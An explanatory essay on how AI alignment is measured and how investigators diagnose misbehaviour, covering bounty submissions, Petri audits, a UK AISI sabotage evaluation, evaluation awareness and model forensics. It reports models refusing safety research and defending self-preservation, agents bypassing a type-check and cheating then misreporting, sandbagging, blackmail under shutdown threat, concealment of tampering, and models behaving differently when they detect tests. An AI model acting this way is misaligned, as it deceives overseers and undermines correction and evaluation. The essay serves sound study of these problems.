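In August and September 2025, Palisade Research offered prizes for examples of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) reports that nine of the 295 submissions won awards. This rate of about 3 per cent does not measure how often agents misbehave.

Contributors could keep refining a scenario until the agent misbehaved, and the 295 entries don't include the versions they abandoned. The criteria also included novelty and "viral potential", so a common but dull failure would probably rank below a rare and dramatic one. Drug regulators face a similar problem with side effects that people report voluntarily. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that official guidance advises against calculating frequencies from such reports.

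The bounty's cases are more useful for diagnosis. In one winning entry, an agent based on OpenAI's o3 had to guess a number between 1 and 1,000,000. It opened the program that checked the guesses, which contained the answer and a warning that any AI whose first guess was correct had almost certainly cheated. The agent guessed 500,000, then gave the right answer, and wrote in its report that it had used a legitimate search method. Confusion does not easily explain the decoy guess and the false report. However, the prompt had told the agent that judges would read only its report, and that admitting a violation would disqualify it. To know how much those sentences contributed, we would need to run the agent without them, but Turtayev and colleagues did not vary the prompts.

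Another winning entry is more ambiguous. An agent looking for security flaws had orders to stop and report if it found data with a special marker. It opened a file containing the marker but carried on for several more steps. It may have disregarded the order or failed to connect it with the file, and these would be different diagnoses.

### Could the model have done better?

OpenAI's paper on Codex, an early model for writing programs, proposed a way to separate misalignment from inability. Under the definition in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), a model is misaligned if it gives answer B when the user would prefer answer A, and two conditions hold:

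- The model is capable of giving A.
- The model is capable of telling situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

If the first condition fails, the model is merely incompetent.

The researchers tested Codex on 158 programming problems. Before each one, they showed it three solved examples, which were either all correct or all contained subtle bugs. Codex wrote worse programs after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, so it was evidently capable of better work. This gap was wider in larger models. Telling Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

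A count of wrong programs would combine problems that were too hard for Codex with problems it could have solved. Comparing its results on prompts with and without buggy code separates the two, which gives a partial diagnosis. The distinction matters for fixing the failures, because a more capable model should do better on problems that were too hard, but may fall even further short of its ability when the prompt contains buggy code.

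The diagnosis is only partial because the researchers didn't test the second condition. They assumed that Codex could easily learn to detect the instruction to write correct code. They also considered whether the prompts had confused the model because they were unfamiliar, but thought this unlikely because Codex's training data contained plenty of bad code. One problem they acknowledged with the definition is that users want several things at once, such as a program that is correct, fast and easy to read. A model that could have done better on one of these might still have been unable to give an answer the user would prefer overall.

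A model may be able to tell what a user wants but not have done so in a particular case. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder remove a suspicious payment to himself from the company's records. In a separate run of the same scenario, it recognised that a notice to investors would be misleading and refused to send it. The refusal shows that GPT-5.5 could recognise the problem, but not that it did so in the run where it helped.

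### How much does one positive test show?

Suppose investigators have a test for knowing departures. It catches 80 per cent of them, but also gives a false alarm for 10 per cent of other acts. They apply it to 10,000 acts that a monitoring system has flagged as suspicious, of which 1 per cent are in fact knowing departures. If an act tests positive, the probability that it was a knowing departure is

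$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.8}{0.01 \times 0.8 + 0.99 \times 0.1} \approx 0.07$$

| | Knowing departures | Other acts | Share that are knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flagged acts | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Positive on one test | 80 | 990 | 7% |
| Positive on two independent tests | 64 | 99 | 39% |
| Positive on two tests that share half their false alarms | 64 | 495 | 11% |

A positive result is weak evidence here because the other acts outnumber knowing departures by 99 to 1. A second positive result raises the probability of a knowing departure to 39 per cent, but only if the tests are independent, so that a false alarm on one doesn't make a false alarm on the other more likely.

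That is doubtful when both tests examine the same model. For instance, one test might look for guilty remarks in the model's chain of thought, and the other might question the model afterwards. If the model treated the whole task as role-play, it could sound guilty in both. The last row shows what happens if half of the first test's false alarms recur on the second. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends combining evidence from sources that are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason.

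The result also depends heavily on the starting figure of 1 per cent, which is invented. If 20 per cent of flagged acts were knowing departures, a single positive result would raise the probability to 67 per cent. The same post lists ten worrying behaviours for which investigators found more benign explanations, such as confusion about the instructions. That supports a low starting figure, but the list was meant to show that benign explanations are common, so we can't use it to estimate how common they are.

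A test that is too weak to diagnose one act can still measure a rate. Here 1,070 acts, or 10.7 per cent, test positive. If investigators know how accurate the test is, they can work backwards to the true rate:

$$\frac{0.107 - 0.1}{0.8 - 0.1} = 0.01$$

They can do this without knowing which of the 1,070 acts were knowing departures. But the estimate is sensitive to errors in the assumed false-alarm rate. If they thought the rate was 9 per cent when it was really 10, they would conclude that 2.4 per cent of all the acts were knowing departures, more than twice the true figure.

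### Where the medical analogy fails

Doctors screen for disease by giving many people a cheap test, then examining those who test positive more thoroughly. Some investigations of AI follow the same pattern. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged, and then studied three incidents in depth. Measuring alignment is more like surveying how common a disease is, because the aim is to estimate a rate, not to list patients to treat.

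The analogy is weakest on the accuracy of the tests. Doctors can check a screening test against a biopsy, or wait to see who falls ill. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They discuss a model that was rewarded in training for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have been planning to fool the monitor, or just have acquired a habit of criticising some nationalities without representing the monitor at all. Researchers can't use the case to check a deception test until they can tell which, and without such checks,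 figures like 80 and 10 per cent remain guesses.

A model may also detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour, which a tumour doesn't do when scanned. And while a disease is usually a definite condition, a model may not have a single coherent motive for investigators to find.

Investigators of AI have an advantage over doctors because they can rerun a case. If a patient takes an aspirin and her headache goes away, nobody can go back and find out whether it would have gone away anyway. But if someone saved the files and messages a model was given, investigators can give them to the model again with one changed, and see what the model does over a hundred runs.

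## How is alignment measured, and what does a score show?

Running one saved job a hundred times gives a failure rate for that job, but developers and their customers usually want a figure for the whole model. To produce that figure, somebody has to choose which situations to include, what counts as a failure and who judges. These choices imply a definition of alignment, even if nobody states it.

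| Measure | What the score counts | What "aligned" means here | How a model could score well and still fail people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference win rate | How often judges prefer the model's answer to another model's | Giving people the answers they say they prefer | By flattering them |
| Compliance with a written specification | How often behaviour follows a set of instructions or principles | Doing what the document's writer intended | By following a bad document |
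| Honesty test | How often the model's statements are true, or match what it believes | Meeting one particular value | By being honest about a harmful plan |
| Similarity to surveyed opinion | How closely the model's answers to poll questions match a population's | Sharing that population's views | By sharing its prejudices |
| Automated behavioural audit | How often, or how badly, the model misbehaves in simulated situations | Avoiding the behaviour on the auditors' list, such as deceiving users | By misbehaving in ways nobody listed |

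InstructGPT's 85 per cent win rate against GPT-3 was the share of comparisons in which people preferred its output, and the public website Chatbot Arena collects similar votes from its visitors. IFEval, a test of instruction-following, is a simple specification test because a program can check its requirements, such as a minimum number of words. Testing whether a model follows a constitution requires a judge. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* describes an experiment in which Shen and colleagues scored AI systems' solutions against the ethical principles in Claude's constitution. Teams of agents met business goals better than single agents did, but followed the principles less well. A good score for one model may therefore overstate how well a team of them would do.

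Opinion similarity is the hardest of these scores to interpret. Suppose 60 per cent of a country's adults support a new tax, and a model's answer favours it in 95 of 100 runs. The gap is 35 percentage points. If the answer favoured the tax in 60 runs and opposed it in 40, the gap would be zero, but each user would get an arbitrary answer.

### Conflicting goals in a mixed group

Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, measure misalignment in a group of people and machines instead of in a single model. Their score for a problem area is the probability that two members picked at random have incompatible goals. If each member has at most one goal, and any two different goals exclude each other, the score is

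$$\frac{\sum_{g<h} 2\,n_g\,n_h}{n(n-1)}$$

where $n$ is the size of the group, $n_g$ is the number of members with goal $g$, and the sum covers every pair of different goals.

Suppose ten members have a stake in the billing program. Six want correct invoices above all. Three, including the coding assistant, want the tests to pass tonight. The last has no goal, so it conflicts with no one. The score is $2 \times 6 \times 3 / (10 \times 9) = 0.4$.

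The full version also allows for partial conflicts between goals, and it gives each member a weight from 0 to 1 for how much they care about the problem area. Each conflict between two members is multiplied by the geometric mean of their weights. If the three who want passing tests have a weight of 0.25 and everyone else has a weight of 1, each conflict counts half and the score falls to 0.2. The overall score is the average across problem areas.

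The 0.4 describes the group and would be the same if a person with the same goal replaced the assistant. To measure how misaligned the assistant is with the others, we can count only the pairs that include it. It conflicts with six of the other nine members, or 67 per cent. With this approach, people must specify whom a system is aligned with. In an earlier version of the paper, Kierans, Hazan and Dori-Hacohen point out that Russian propagandists may consider Facebook's AI well aligned with them.

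However, a group whose members all share a harmful goal scores 0. The formula also needs everyone's goals as inputs, but an AI system's goals are usually what we are trying to find out, so it works better for describing a known conflict than for testing a model.

### One audit, step by step

Petri is an open-source tool for automated audits. Anthropic launched it in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. With Petri 3.0, Anthropic handed its development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people would see the results as independent of any AI company. Based on Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, an audit of the coding assistant could go like this:

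1. The researchers choose or write seeds, which are short descriptions of situations to test. One might describe a developer with a failing test suite and a deadline tonight. Petri comes with more than 170 seeds.
2. A model called the auditor turns the seed into a simulation. It invents the developer, writes the assistant's system prompt and sends the first message.
3. The assistant, called the target, responds. If it opens a file, the auditor makes up the contents. By default, this continues for up to 30 turns.
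4. If the target refuses or remarks that this looks like a test, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else, which creates a new branch of the conversation.
5. A third model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, such as sycophancy. It explains each score and cites the messages that support it.
6. The researchers check some of the transcripts, combine the scores, and report an average or the share of transcripts above some threshold.

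How researchers combine the scores from different branches can change the result. Suppose the assistant mentions in the first two of three branches that it may be in a test, but not in the last. If we count only the last branch, it showed no awareness of being tested. If a mention in any branch counts, it showed awareness, and if we average over the branches, it did so two-thirds of the time. Because of this, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) calculate all three figures in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*.

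Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a full audit in which two auditors each ran 181 seeds on every target, producing 362 transcripts per target. Three judges scored each transcript, giving 1,086 scores per dimension. These amount to far fewer than 1,086 independent observations, because they all come from the same 181 situations.

Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on how many seeds give a model a chance to misbehave. For example, if 20 of the 181 seeds give a model a good opportunity to deceive the user, and it does so in half of them, it deceives users in 5.5 per cent of conversations. With 90 such seeds, the same model would do so in 25 per cent. Comparisons are more reliable because every model faces the same seeds. In the January 2026 audit, Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had requested and then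 misrepresenting them when questioned.

### What a clean result leaves open

The rule of three from drug safety also applies to audits. If an audit finds no failures in 3,000 independent runs, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/3,000, or 1,000 failures in a million uses.

The bound rises if the runs aren't independent. Suppose the 3,000 runs are 100 repetitions of each of 30 scenarios, and each scenario either always or never makes the model fail. The repetitions then add no information, and up to about 10 per cent of similar scenarios could still cause failures. The bound also rises if the judge misses failures. If it catches only 60 per cent of them, the bound for 3,000 independent runs goes from 0.1 to about 0.17 per cent.

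A 0.1 per cent failure rate is a nuisance if the failures are badly named files, but a disaster if they are deleted databases. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that a benchmark score of 99.9 per cent is less informative than the 0.1 per cent of cases that failed, because a safety claim has to rule those cases out. This is right for claims that a system never does something, but not for choosing between two assistants for routine work.

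### An audit that found no sabotage

Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, used an adapted version of Petri to check whether AI research assistants would sabotage safety research. They tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5. In each scenario, the model worked inside an AI company and had a chance to do a research task badly on purpose.

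They built the scenarios by varying four things:

- the purpose of the research, such as making models less inclined to preserve themselves, or just better at mathematics
- the method, such as writing training data or summarising experiments
- whether the model being changed was the target itself or another model
- whether the target worked alone or with a user

Standard Petri auditors sometimes invented suspiciously convenient tools, so the team studied the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, sends to its model. They then gave the target model a similar system prompt and a fixed set of tools.

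They found no confirmed sabotage. The AI judge flagged a small share of conversations. People reviewed a subset of these and found that every conversation in the subset was a false alarm. In most of them, the target had given a reasonable justification for a less than ideal choice.

However, Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 often refused to help. Their refusals depended mostly on the purpose of the research. Whether the research would change the target itself or another model made no overall difference. When refusing, the models sometimes defended models' self-preservation in certain circumstances, and sometimes objected to an AI taking part in its own training without human oversight. Sonnet 4.5 also refused outside the tests, when the researchers asked it to format text that described their scenarios. It said it didn't want to assist with research involving deception.

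A refusal is much less worrying than sabotage because the developers can see it and do the work another way. But refusals also weaken the main result, since a model that refuses a task has no chance to sabotage it. Anyone who shares the concern in *Corrigibility* about systems that resist correction would also want to know why these models object to research that reduces their autonomy.

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a limited set of scenarios and that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident of getting away with it. They also couldn't see GPT-5's full chain of thought. People reviewed conversations the judge had flagged, which could reveal false alarms but not sabotage the judge missed. Without any confirmed cases of sabotage, the team had little to calibrate the judge against.

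UK AISI's summary of the work, *Investigating models for misalignment*, calls the result "encouraging initial evidence". That seems fair, because the audit is evidence against frequent, careless sabotage but provides little evidence about sabotage that is rare or well hidden.

### Does the score measure alignment?

A test has construct validity if it measures the property it is named after. An alignment test can lack it even if its results are perfectly repeatable.

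Scores on alignment tests can depend on a model's ability. Suppose two models always say what they believe, but one can correctly answer 60 per cent of a set of factual questions and the other 90 per cent. They are equally honest, but they would score 60 and 90 on a test that counts true answers. A better test would record each model's answers in a neutral setting, then give it a reason to say something else and check whether its answers change.

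Lack of ability can also make a model look better behaved. When Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. The transcripts suggested that some had missed the honeypots, tempting opportunities to misbehave that researchers plant in a scenario. An assistant that doesn't notice a chance to cheat gets the same score as one that notices it and declines.

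Judges also make mistakes, such as the false alarms in the AISI evaluation. Petri 2.0 used judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which helps only if their errors differ.

### When a model knows it is in a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In the AISI evaluation, the pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be being tested in 17.1 per cent of cases with reasoning switched on, compared with 36.3 per cent for Sonnet 4.5. A model may also notice a test without mentioning it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites an investigation of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity, in which the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 per cent.

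Suppose a model edits tests in 10 per cent of jobs it believes are real, and never in jobs it recognises as evaluations. If it recognises 43 per cent of an audit's jobs, the audit records a rate of 5.7 per cent, which is too low but still useful. If it recognises 99 per cent, the audit records 0.1 per cent. Awareness could also make the recorded rate too high, because a model that thinks nothing is real may see no harm in breaking a rule. This is why cheema criticises Anthropic for publishing how common awareness is, but little or nothing about how it changes the model's behaviour.

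*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that if models can detect tests and adjust to them, a finite set of behavioural tests can't distinguish a model that always behaves well from one that does so only when tested. The result depends on that condition, so evidence that a model can't recognise a particular test makes that test more informative.

Souly and colleagues separate two reasons a model may recognise that it is being tested. The environment may contain clues, such as implausible files, or the task itself may look like something only a tester would request. On ordinary coding jobs, their simulated environment was hard to tell from real work. When models compared records of the two, the most accurate model identified the simulation 62 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise, often because the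 stakes were so high.

### Tests that become training targets

A published test can end up in the training data of later models. Goodhart's law then applies to the test, as it does to any other proxy. Anthropic lists this contamination among the reasons that hand-built evaluations lose validity. It offers a tool called Bloom, included in Petri 3.0, that generates new tests for a behaviour researchers specify.

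A model may score higher on a safety test without having seen the questions. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues, who trained models on texts that described how evaluations work, but not on the safety benchmarks themselves. The models then refused harmful prompts more often on those benchmarks, so their scores rose.

Audit designers can also mistake a proxy for what they want to measure. Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic by revising them until target models mentioned being tested less often. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and Anthropic acknowledges that it has no concrete evidence of how much the changes reduced this unspoken awareness.

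### What developers reply, and what has improved

An unrealistic task may matter less than it seems. Souly and colleagues point out that if a model will do the same kinds of job in real use, any suspicion those jobs cause will occur there too, so the test remains representative. This argument holds for common jobs, but not for rare, high-stakes ones that models don't yet do.

Developers also combine audits with other methods. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits that look for new problems. Monitoring real work avoids the problem of unrealistic tests, but someone has to notice a failure, and by then it may have done damage. Using several methods doesn't guarantee that developers will judge a problem correctly either. Anthropic's audits, for example, missed how severe the behaviour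 behind its 2026 security incidents was.

The simulations have improved. Anthropic's revised seeds, together with a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages, reduced Claude models' expressed awareness of being tested by a median of 47 per cent. Other researchers measure the realism win rate, which is how often a model shown an audit and a real conversation picks the audit as the real one. A model that couldn't tell them apart would pick the audit 50 per cent of the time.

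In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. In audits for reward hacking, the average realism win rate rose from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent, but the rate of hacking didn't change significantly. This is some evidence that the less realistic audits weren't badly wrong about that behaviour.

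*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) had the auditor draft several versions of each message and get feedback from a copy of the target. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the realism win rate rose from 10 to 26 per cent. However, an ordinary audit with the same computing budget produced more concerning behaviour. Researchers looking for a model's worst behaviour may therefore prefer a long, less realistic search, while those predicting its normal behaviour need realism.

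### Profiles instead of single scores

Even a valid score for a model may not apply to a product built on it. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical medical services that use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes on the model's first answer. The other adds software that makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. A test of the model alone would give both services the same score, although the second is much safer.

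They had two trained coders check 16 benchmarks for eight features that matter in use. None of the benchmarks scored whether an answer helps the user verify it, and only one gave even partial attention to whether users can steer how the model works. They propose replacing single scores with an alignment profile, which has four parts:

- evidence about the model itself
- evidence about how it behaves with users, on each of the eight features
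- evidence of how these results change with the surrounding software
- a statement of which products the claim covers

One study tested whether the surrounding software matters, using 180 transcripts from three models in four set-ups. One was a plain chatbot, one asked clarifying questions first, one proposed a plan for the user to confirm, and one had instructions to help the user check the answer. Coders who didn't know which set-up they were reading scored each transcript from 0 to 2 for how well the model helped the user check the answer. The last set-up raised Claude Opus 4.7's average from 0.42 to the maximum of 2. GPT-4o scored 0.33 in every set-up, and Llama 4 Scout did best as a plain chatbot.

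The result for Claude is less impressive because Claude was told to do what the coders were scoring, so the result partly shows that it follows instructions. But the difference between the models supports the main argument, since a company that saw Claude improve and expected the same from GPT-4o would have been wrong.

To the objection that only tests of the model itself allow fair comparisons between companies, Vishwarupe and colleagues respond by suggesting that everyone test models in the same fixed set-ups. They also consider the objection that companies already learn from A/B tests and usage data, and reply that such data show whether a product meets the company's goals, not whether users can check its answers. For example, users liked the sycophantic GPT-4o update in A/B tests.

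A profile of separate scores is better than a single average, even though a company can more easily advertise its best results and leave buyers to find the worst. In an average, a high score for politeness can hide a low one for honesty.

### Can anyone certify that a system is aligned?

All these methods produce evidence, whereas engineers can sometimes prove that a program is correct for every possible input. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, shows that no procedure can do this for alignment in general while meeting three conditions:

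- It never certifies a misaligned system.
- It never rejects an aligned one.
- It finishes in a reasonable time, even for large systems.

Any two of these are possible together. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves a similar result by a different method.

Part of the difficulty is computational. For common neural networks, the checking problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. For systems that can carry out any computation, Rice's theorem rules out a method that always gives the right answer, however long it runs. Agarwal notes that today's language models have limited memory and precision, so they don't strictly belong in that category, and the NP-hardness result is the relevant one for them.

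The other difficulty is that a test may not give enough information to tell an aligned system from a misaligned one. Suppose a system receives a number between 0 and 1, and we call it aligned if it answers "yes" to at least 95 per cent of them. A system that says yes only to numbers above 0.04 is aligned, and one that says yes only to numbers above 0.06 is not. Their answers differ only between 0.04 and 0.06, so a tester could try a million numbers outside that range without telling them apart.

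But a tester who knew to try 0.05 would need only one test. Agarwal proves that after $n$ tests, a tester who never certifies a misaligned system may have to reject aligned systems covering at least $\frac{1}{2(n+1)}$ of the range, which is 5 per cent for nine tests. The proof puts the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems where the tester didn't test. These worst-case results don't show that a typical system is this hard to check.

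Nobody knows exactly which situations to test a language model in, but some are more worth testing than others. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* argues that limited samples tend to miss rare situations where mistakes are very harmful, so overseers should concentrate on safety-critical cases instead of covering everything evenly.

Proofs are also possible for restricted claims. Agarwal trained a very small network and tested it with a method that never certifies falsely. The method certified regions covering up to 49 per cent of the inputs that mattered, but was inconclusive for regions covering 64 per cent or more. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) argue for building systems from operations already proved to be aligned, instead of trying to verify an arbitrary model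 afterwards. Nobody has yet built a general-purpose assistant that way.

A company can also prove things about the software around a model. It may be unable to prove that its coding assistant will never try to edit a test, but it could prove that the file system rejects every attempt. That would protect the tests even if the assistant were misaligned, provided the proof covers every way of changing them.

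## How do investigators find out why a model misbehaved?

A file system that rejects every edit would protect the developer's tests, but it wouldn't explain why the coding assistant tried to change them. At least six explanations fit the attempt, and each suggests a different experiment.

| Explanation | What happened | A test that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | The assistant took "get the tests to pass" as permission to update them | Say plainly that the tests must stay as they are |
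| Lack of ability | It couldn't tell that the program's totals were wrong | Ask it separately to check the totals |
| Belief that this is a game or test | It thought the invoices were fictional and the aim was to find a trick | Make the files and the task more realistic |
| Input read as an attack | It thought an outsider had planted the comment "don't edit the tests", and ignored it | Put the same rule in the developer's own message |
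| Reward seeking | It aimed for whatever would score well | Tell it that a different check will grade the work |
| Knowing departure | It knew the developer would object and edited the tests anyway | See whether it hides the edit, and whether it persists once the rule is clear |

These explanations can overlap. For example, a reward-seeking assistant may also know that the developer would object.

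### From reasoning to experiments

Model forensics is the study of why a model took a particular action. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* makes the general case for it, and the underlying paper, *Model Incrimination*, tries it out in six simulated settings. Investigators first read the model's chain of thought to form hypotheses about what it was doing. They then work out what each hypothesis predicts and check those predictions with counterfactual tests, rerunning the model with one feature of its situation changed.

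A chain of thought can be misleading, so investigators use it as a source of ideas, not as proof. It is still hard to replace, because even with a perfect tool for answering yes-or-no questions about a model, investigators would have to know which questions to ask. For example, when Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results, few people would have thought to ask whether it believed it was under attack.

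Investigators can also test whether a line of reasoning contributed to the misbehaviour. Aditya Singh, Gerson Kroiz and colleagues gave DeepSeek R1 an easy maths test and asked it to report anything suspicious. R1 found a note from a "previous instance" of itself, which had made the questions easy so that nobody could properly assess the models for use in autonomous weapons. R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9 per cent of runs, often reasoning that it was the same model and should act consistently. When the note came from a whistleblowing employee instead, the rate fell to 7.4 per cent. Using the original note again, the researchers made R1 rewrite any sentence that appealed to the previous instance. The rate fell from 46.9 to 33 per cent, so this reasoning contributed to the deception but wasn't the only cause.

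Counterfactual tests are hard to run well. An edit may change more than investigators intended, or fail to remove what they targeted. Removing one cause may also have no visible effect because another is enough to produce the behaviour. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) varied 12 features of a model's surroundings and estimated the effect of each. It also took steps to avoid circular analysis, in which researchers use the same data to suggest a hypothesis and to confirm it.

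All of this requires investigators to rerun the case, which may be impossible if nobody saved the files or a live website has since changed. Models also make different choices on different runs, so many reruns can show what makes an action more likely, but not exactly what happened the first time. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites work that treats this randomness as a fundamental limit on reconstructing what an agent did.

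### A blocked commit

In one setting from *Model Incrimination*, Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gets a small programming job. It has to set up a type checker, which looks for mismatched kinds of data, to run automatically before every commit (a saved set of changes). It then has to commit one new file. But the code already contains many type errors, so the checker blocks the commit. Kimi can either fix all the errors or violate its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypasses the check in 13 per cent of runs.

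In its chain of thought, Kimi often remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, and sometimes claims that its approach is more proper than the user's. This suggests laziness, which here means a tendency to choose the option that takes less effort. If so, Kimi should take the workaround less often when there are fewer errors to fix. When the researchers reduced the number of errors, the rate of workarounds fell smoothly.

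Kimi may instead have misunderstood the job and thought the errors should stay. If so, it should sometimes recommend leaving them when someone describes the situation and asks what to do, but it never did. This is weaker evidence against a misunderstanding than it seems, because Kimi can judge its own conduct much more leniently than it judges the same conduct from outside, as it did in a guessing game discussed below.

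Even if laziness is the cause, Kimi may not have known that the user would object. The researchers looked for signs of concealment by letting Kimi choose between a narrow review of its work, which would miss the workaround, and a broad one, which would find it. A model trying to hide a workaround should choose the narrow review more often after using one than after fixing all the errors, but Kimi didn't.

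The question is still open because Kimi might have hidden nothing for several other reasons. It may have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice of review, or been willing to take a shortcut but not to cover it up. The last possibility matters most because a model can knowingly depart from what is wanted without hiding it, just as an employee can leave early every Friday knowing that the boss minds, but would admit it if asked.

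The low rate of workarounds also makes concealment harder to detect. 100 runs would produce only about 13 workarounds, and a model that hid one in five would have about a 1 in 18 chance of hiding none of them. *Model Incrimination* treats the laziness as real but expresses limited confidence that Kimi didn't know it was going against the user's wishes. This seems right. A more direct test would be to tell Kimi that the user prefers no commit to one that avoids the check. If Kimi still took the workaround, it would be hard to believe that it didn't know.

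### Why did Kimi K2.5 warn investors?

Singh and colleagues designed a setting in which a later model, Kimi K2.5, is told to make a drone company's email to investors as compelling as possible. In the company's files, it finds a legal review showing that the largest client, a government security agency in Myanmar, uses the product to monitor an ethnic minority. In 65 per cent of runs, Kimi adds a warning to the email. The warning goes against Kimi's instruction, although many people would approve of it.

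The researchers changed the files and instructions to find out which concerns mattered.

| Change | Runs with a warning |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The legal review contains nothing troubling | 0% |
| The ethical content is gone (the product monitors vehicles, not people) | 35% |
| No sentence about automation and rarely checked logs | 51% |
| The review states that investors face no risk | 54% |
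| The review states that the operations are lawful | 56% |
| Kimi learns that a warning would seriously damage the company | 64% |
| Several of the relevant factors are gone at once | About 3% |

Ethical concern has the largest effect of any single factor, but Kimi still warns investors in about a third of runs without it. Only removing several factors together brings the rate close to zero.

Testing factors one at a time can also hide a real cause. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden at first reduced the rate only from 65 to 59 per cent. After the researchers had removed several other reasons to give a warning, including signs that the company was misleading investors, the same change reduced it from 19 to 3 per cent. The stronger reasons had masked the country's effect.

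The recipient mattered even more. Kimi gave a warning in 88 per cent of emails to the company's board, but in 29 per cent of those to a reporter, 23 per cent of those to a regulator and 11 per cent of those to landlords. The warnings seem aimed more at protecting people who are about to make a financial decision without all the facts than at exposing abuses, because in that case the reporter and the regulator should have received them more often.

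That makes the effect of the ethical content harder to interpret. A company that monitors vehicles is also less likely to face a scandal that costs its investors money. Removing the ethical content may therefore have weakened the financial reason too, and this may account for some of the 30-point fall.

### Suspicious behaviour with ordinary causes

Investigators have often found a less alarming explanation than the behaviour first suggested. Most of the cases below come from *If we had a misalignment warning shot*. The figures for R1 are from Singh and colleagues, and the shutdown figures are from Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* A prompt injection is an instruction that an outsider hides in material the model reads, and a jailbreak is an attempt to trick a model into breaking its rules.

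| Behaviour | What people might suspect | Explanation and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 blackmails people when threatened with deletion | Self-preservation | The prompt told it to consider what its situation meant for its goals. Without that instruction, blackmail fell from 86% to 18%. |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro avoids a shutdown | Self-preservation | Its instructions conflicted. Compliance rose from 84% to 100% when they gave shutdown priority. |
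| DeepSeek R1 fails an arithmetic test on purpose | Avoiding retraining | It thought the user wanted a low score. Clearer documents reduced this from 60.5% to 4.2%. |
| Claude Opus 4.5 makes up search results when the real ones contain fake, damaging claims about Anthropic | Deception | It took the claims for a prompt injection, which its training had taught it to ignore. |
| Claude models refuse to help with some safety research | Protecting AI systems from change | They may have taken the requests for jailbreak attempts, judging by similar cases that Anthropic investigated. |
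| Gemini 3 Pro uses tools it was told not to use | Deception | Nobody had told it what to do if the permitted tool failed. Clear instructions ended the behaviour. |
| Kimi K2 Thinking copies sample answers into a prompt meant to teach general maths skills | Reward hacking | It used poor judgement. It stopped when it had to note after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this. |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro takes undesirable actions in tests | Unsafe goals | It often saw the setting as a puzzle or a simulation without consequences. |

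Some of these explanations are more reassuring than others. In the original blackmail test, Anthropic gave Claude control of a fictional company's email account. Claude discovered that an executive planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. that day and was having an affair, and it tried to blackmail the executive. In the table's version of the test, one instruction accounts for most of the blackmail, but a model that blackmails people in 18 per cent of runs without that instruction still has a serious problem. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original tests.

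Prompts also seem to matter in more realistic settings. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and Ho (2026) gave Gemini models coding tasks in Google's own alignment research code, with opportunities to pursue goals of their own. The models didn't scheme unprompted, but they sometimes did when the prompt encouraged them to be goal-directed or aware of their situation, or gave them a hidden goal.

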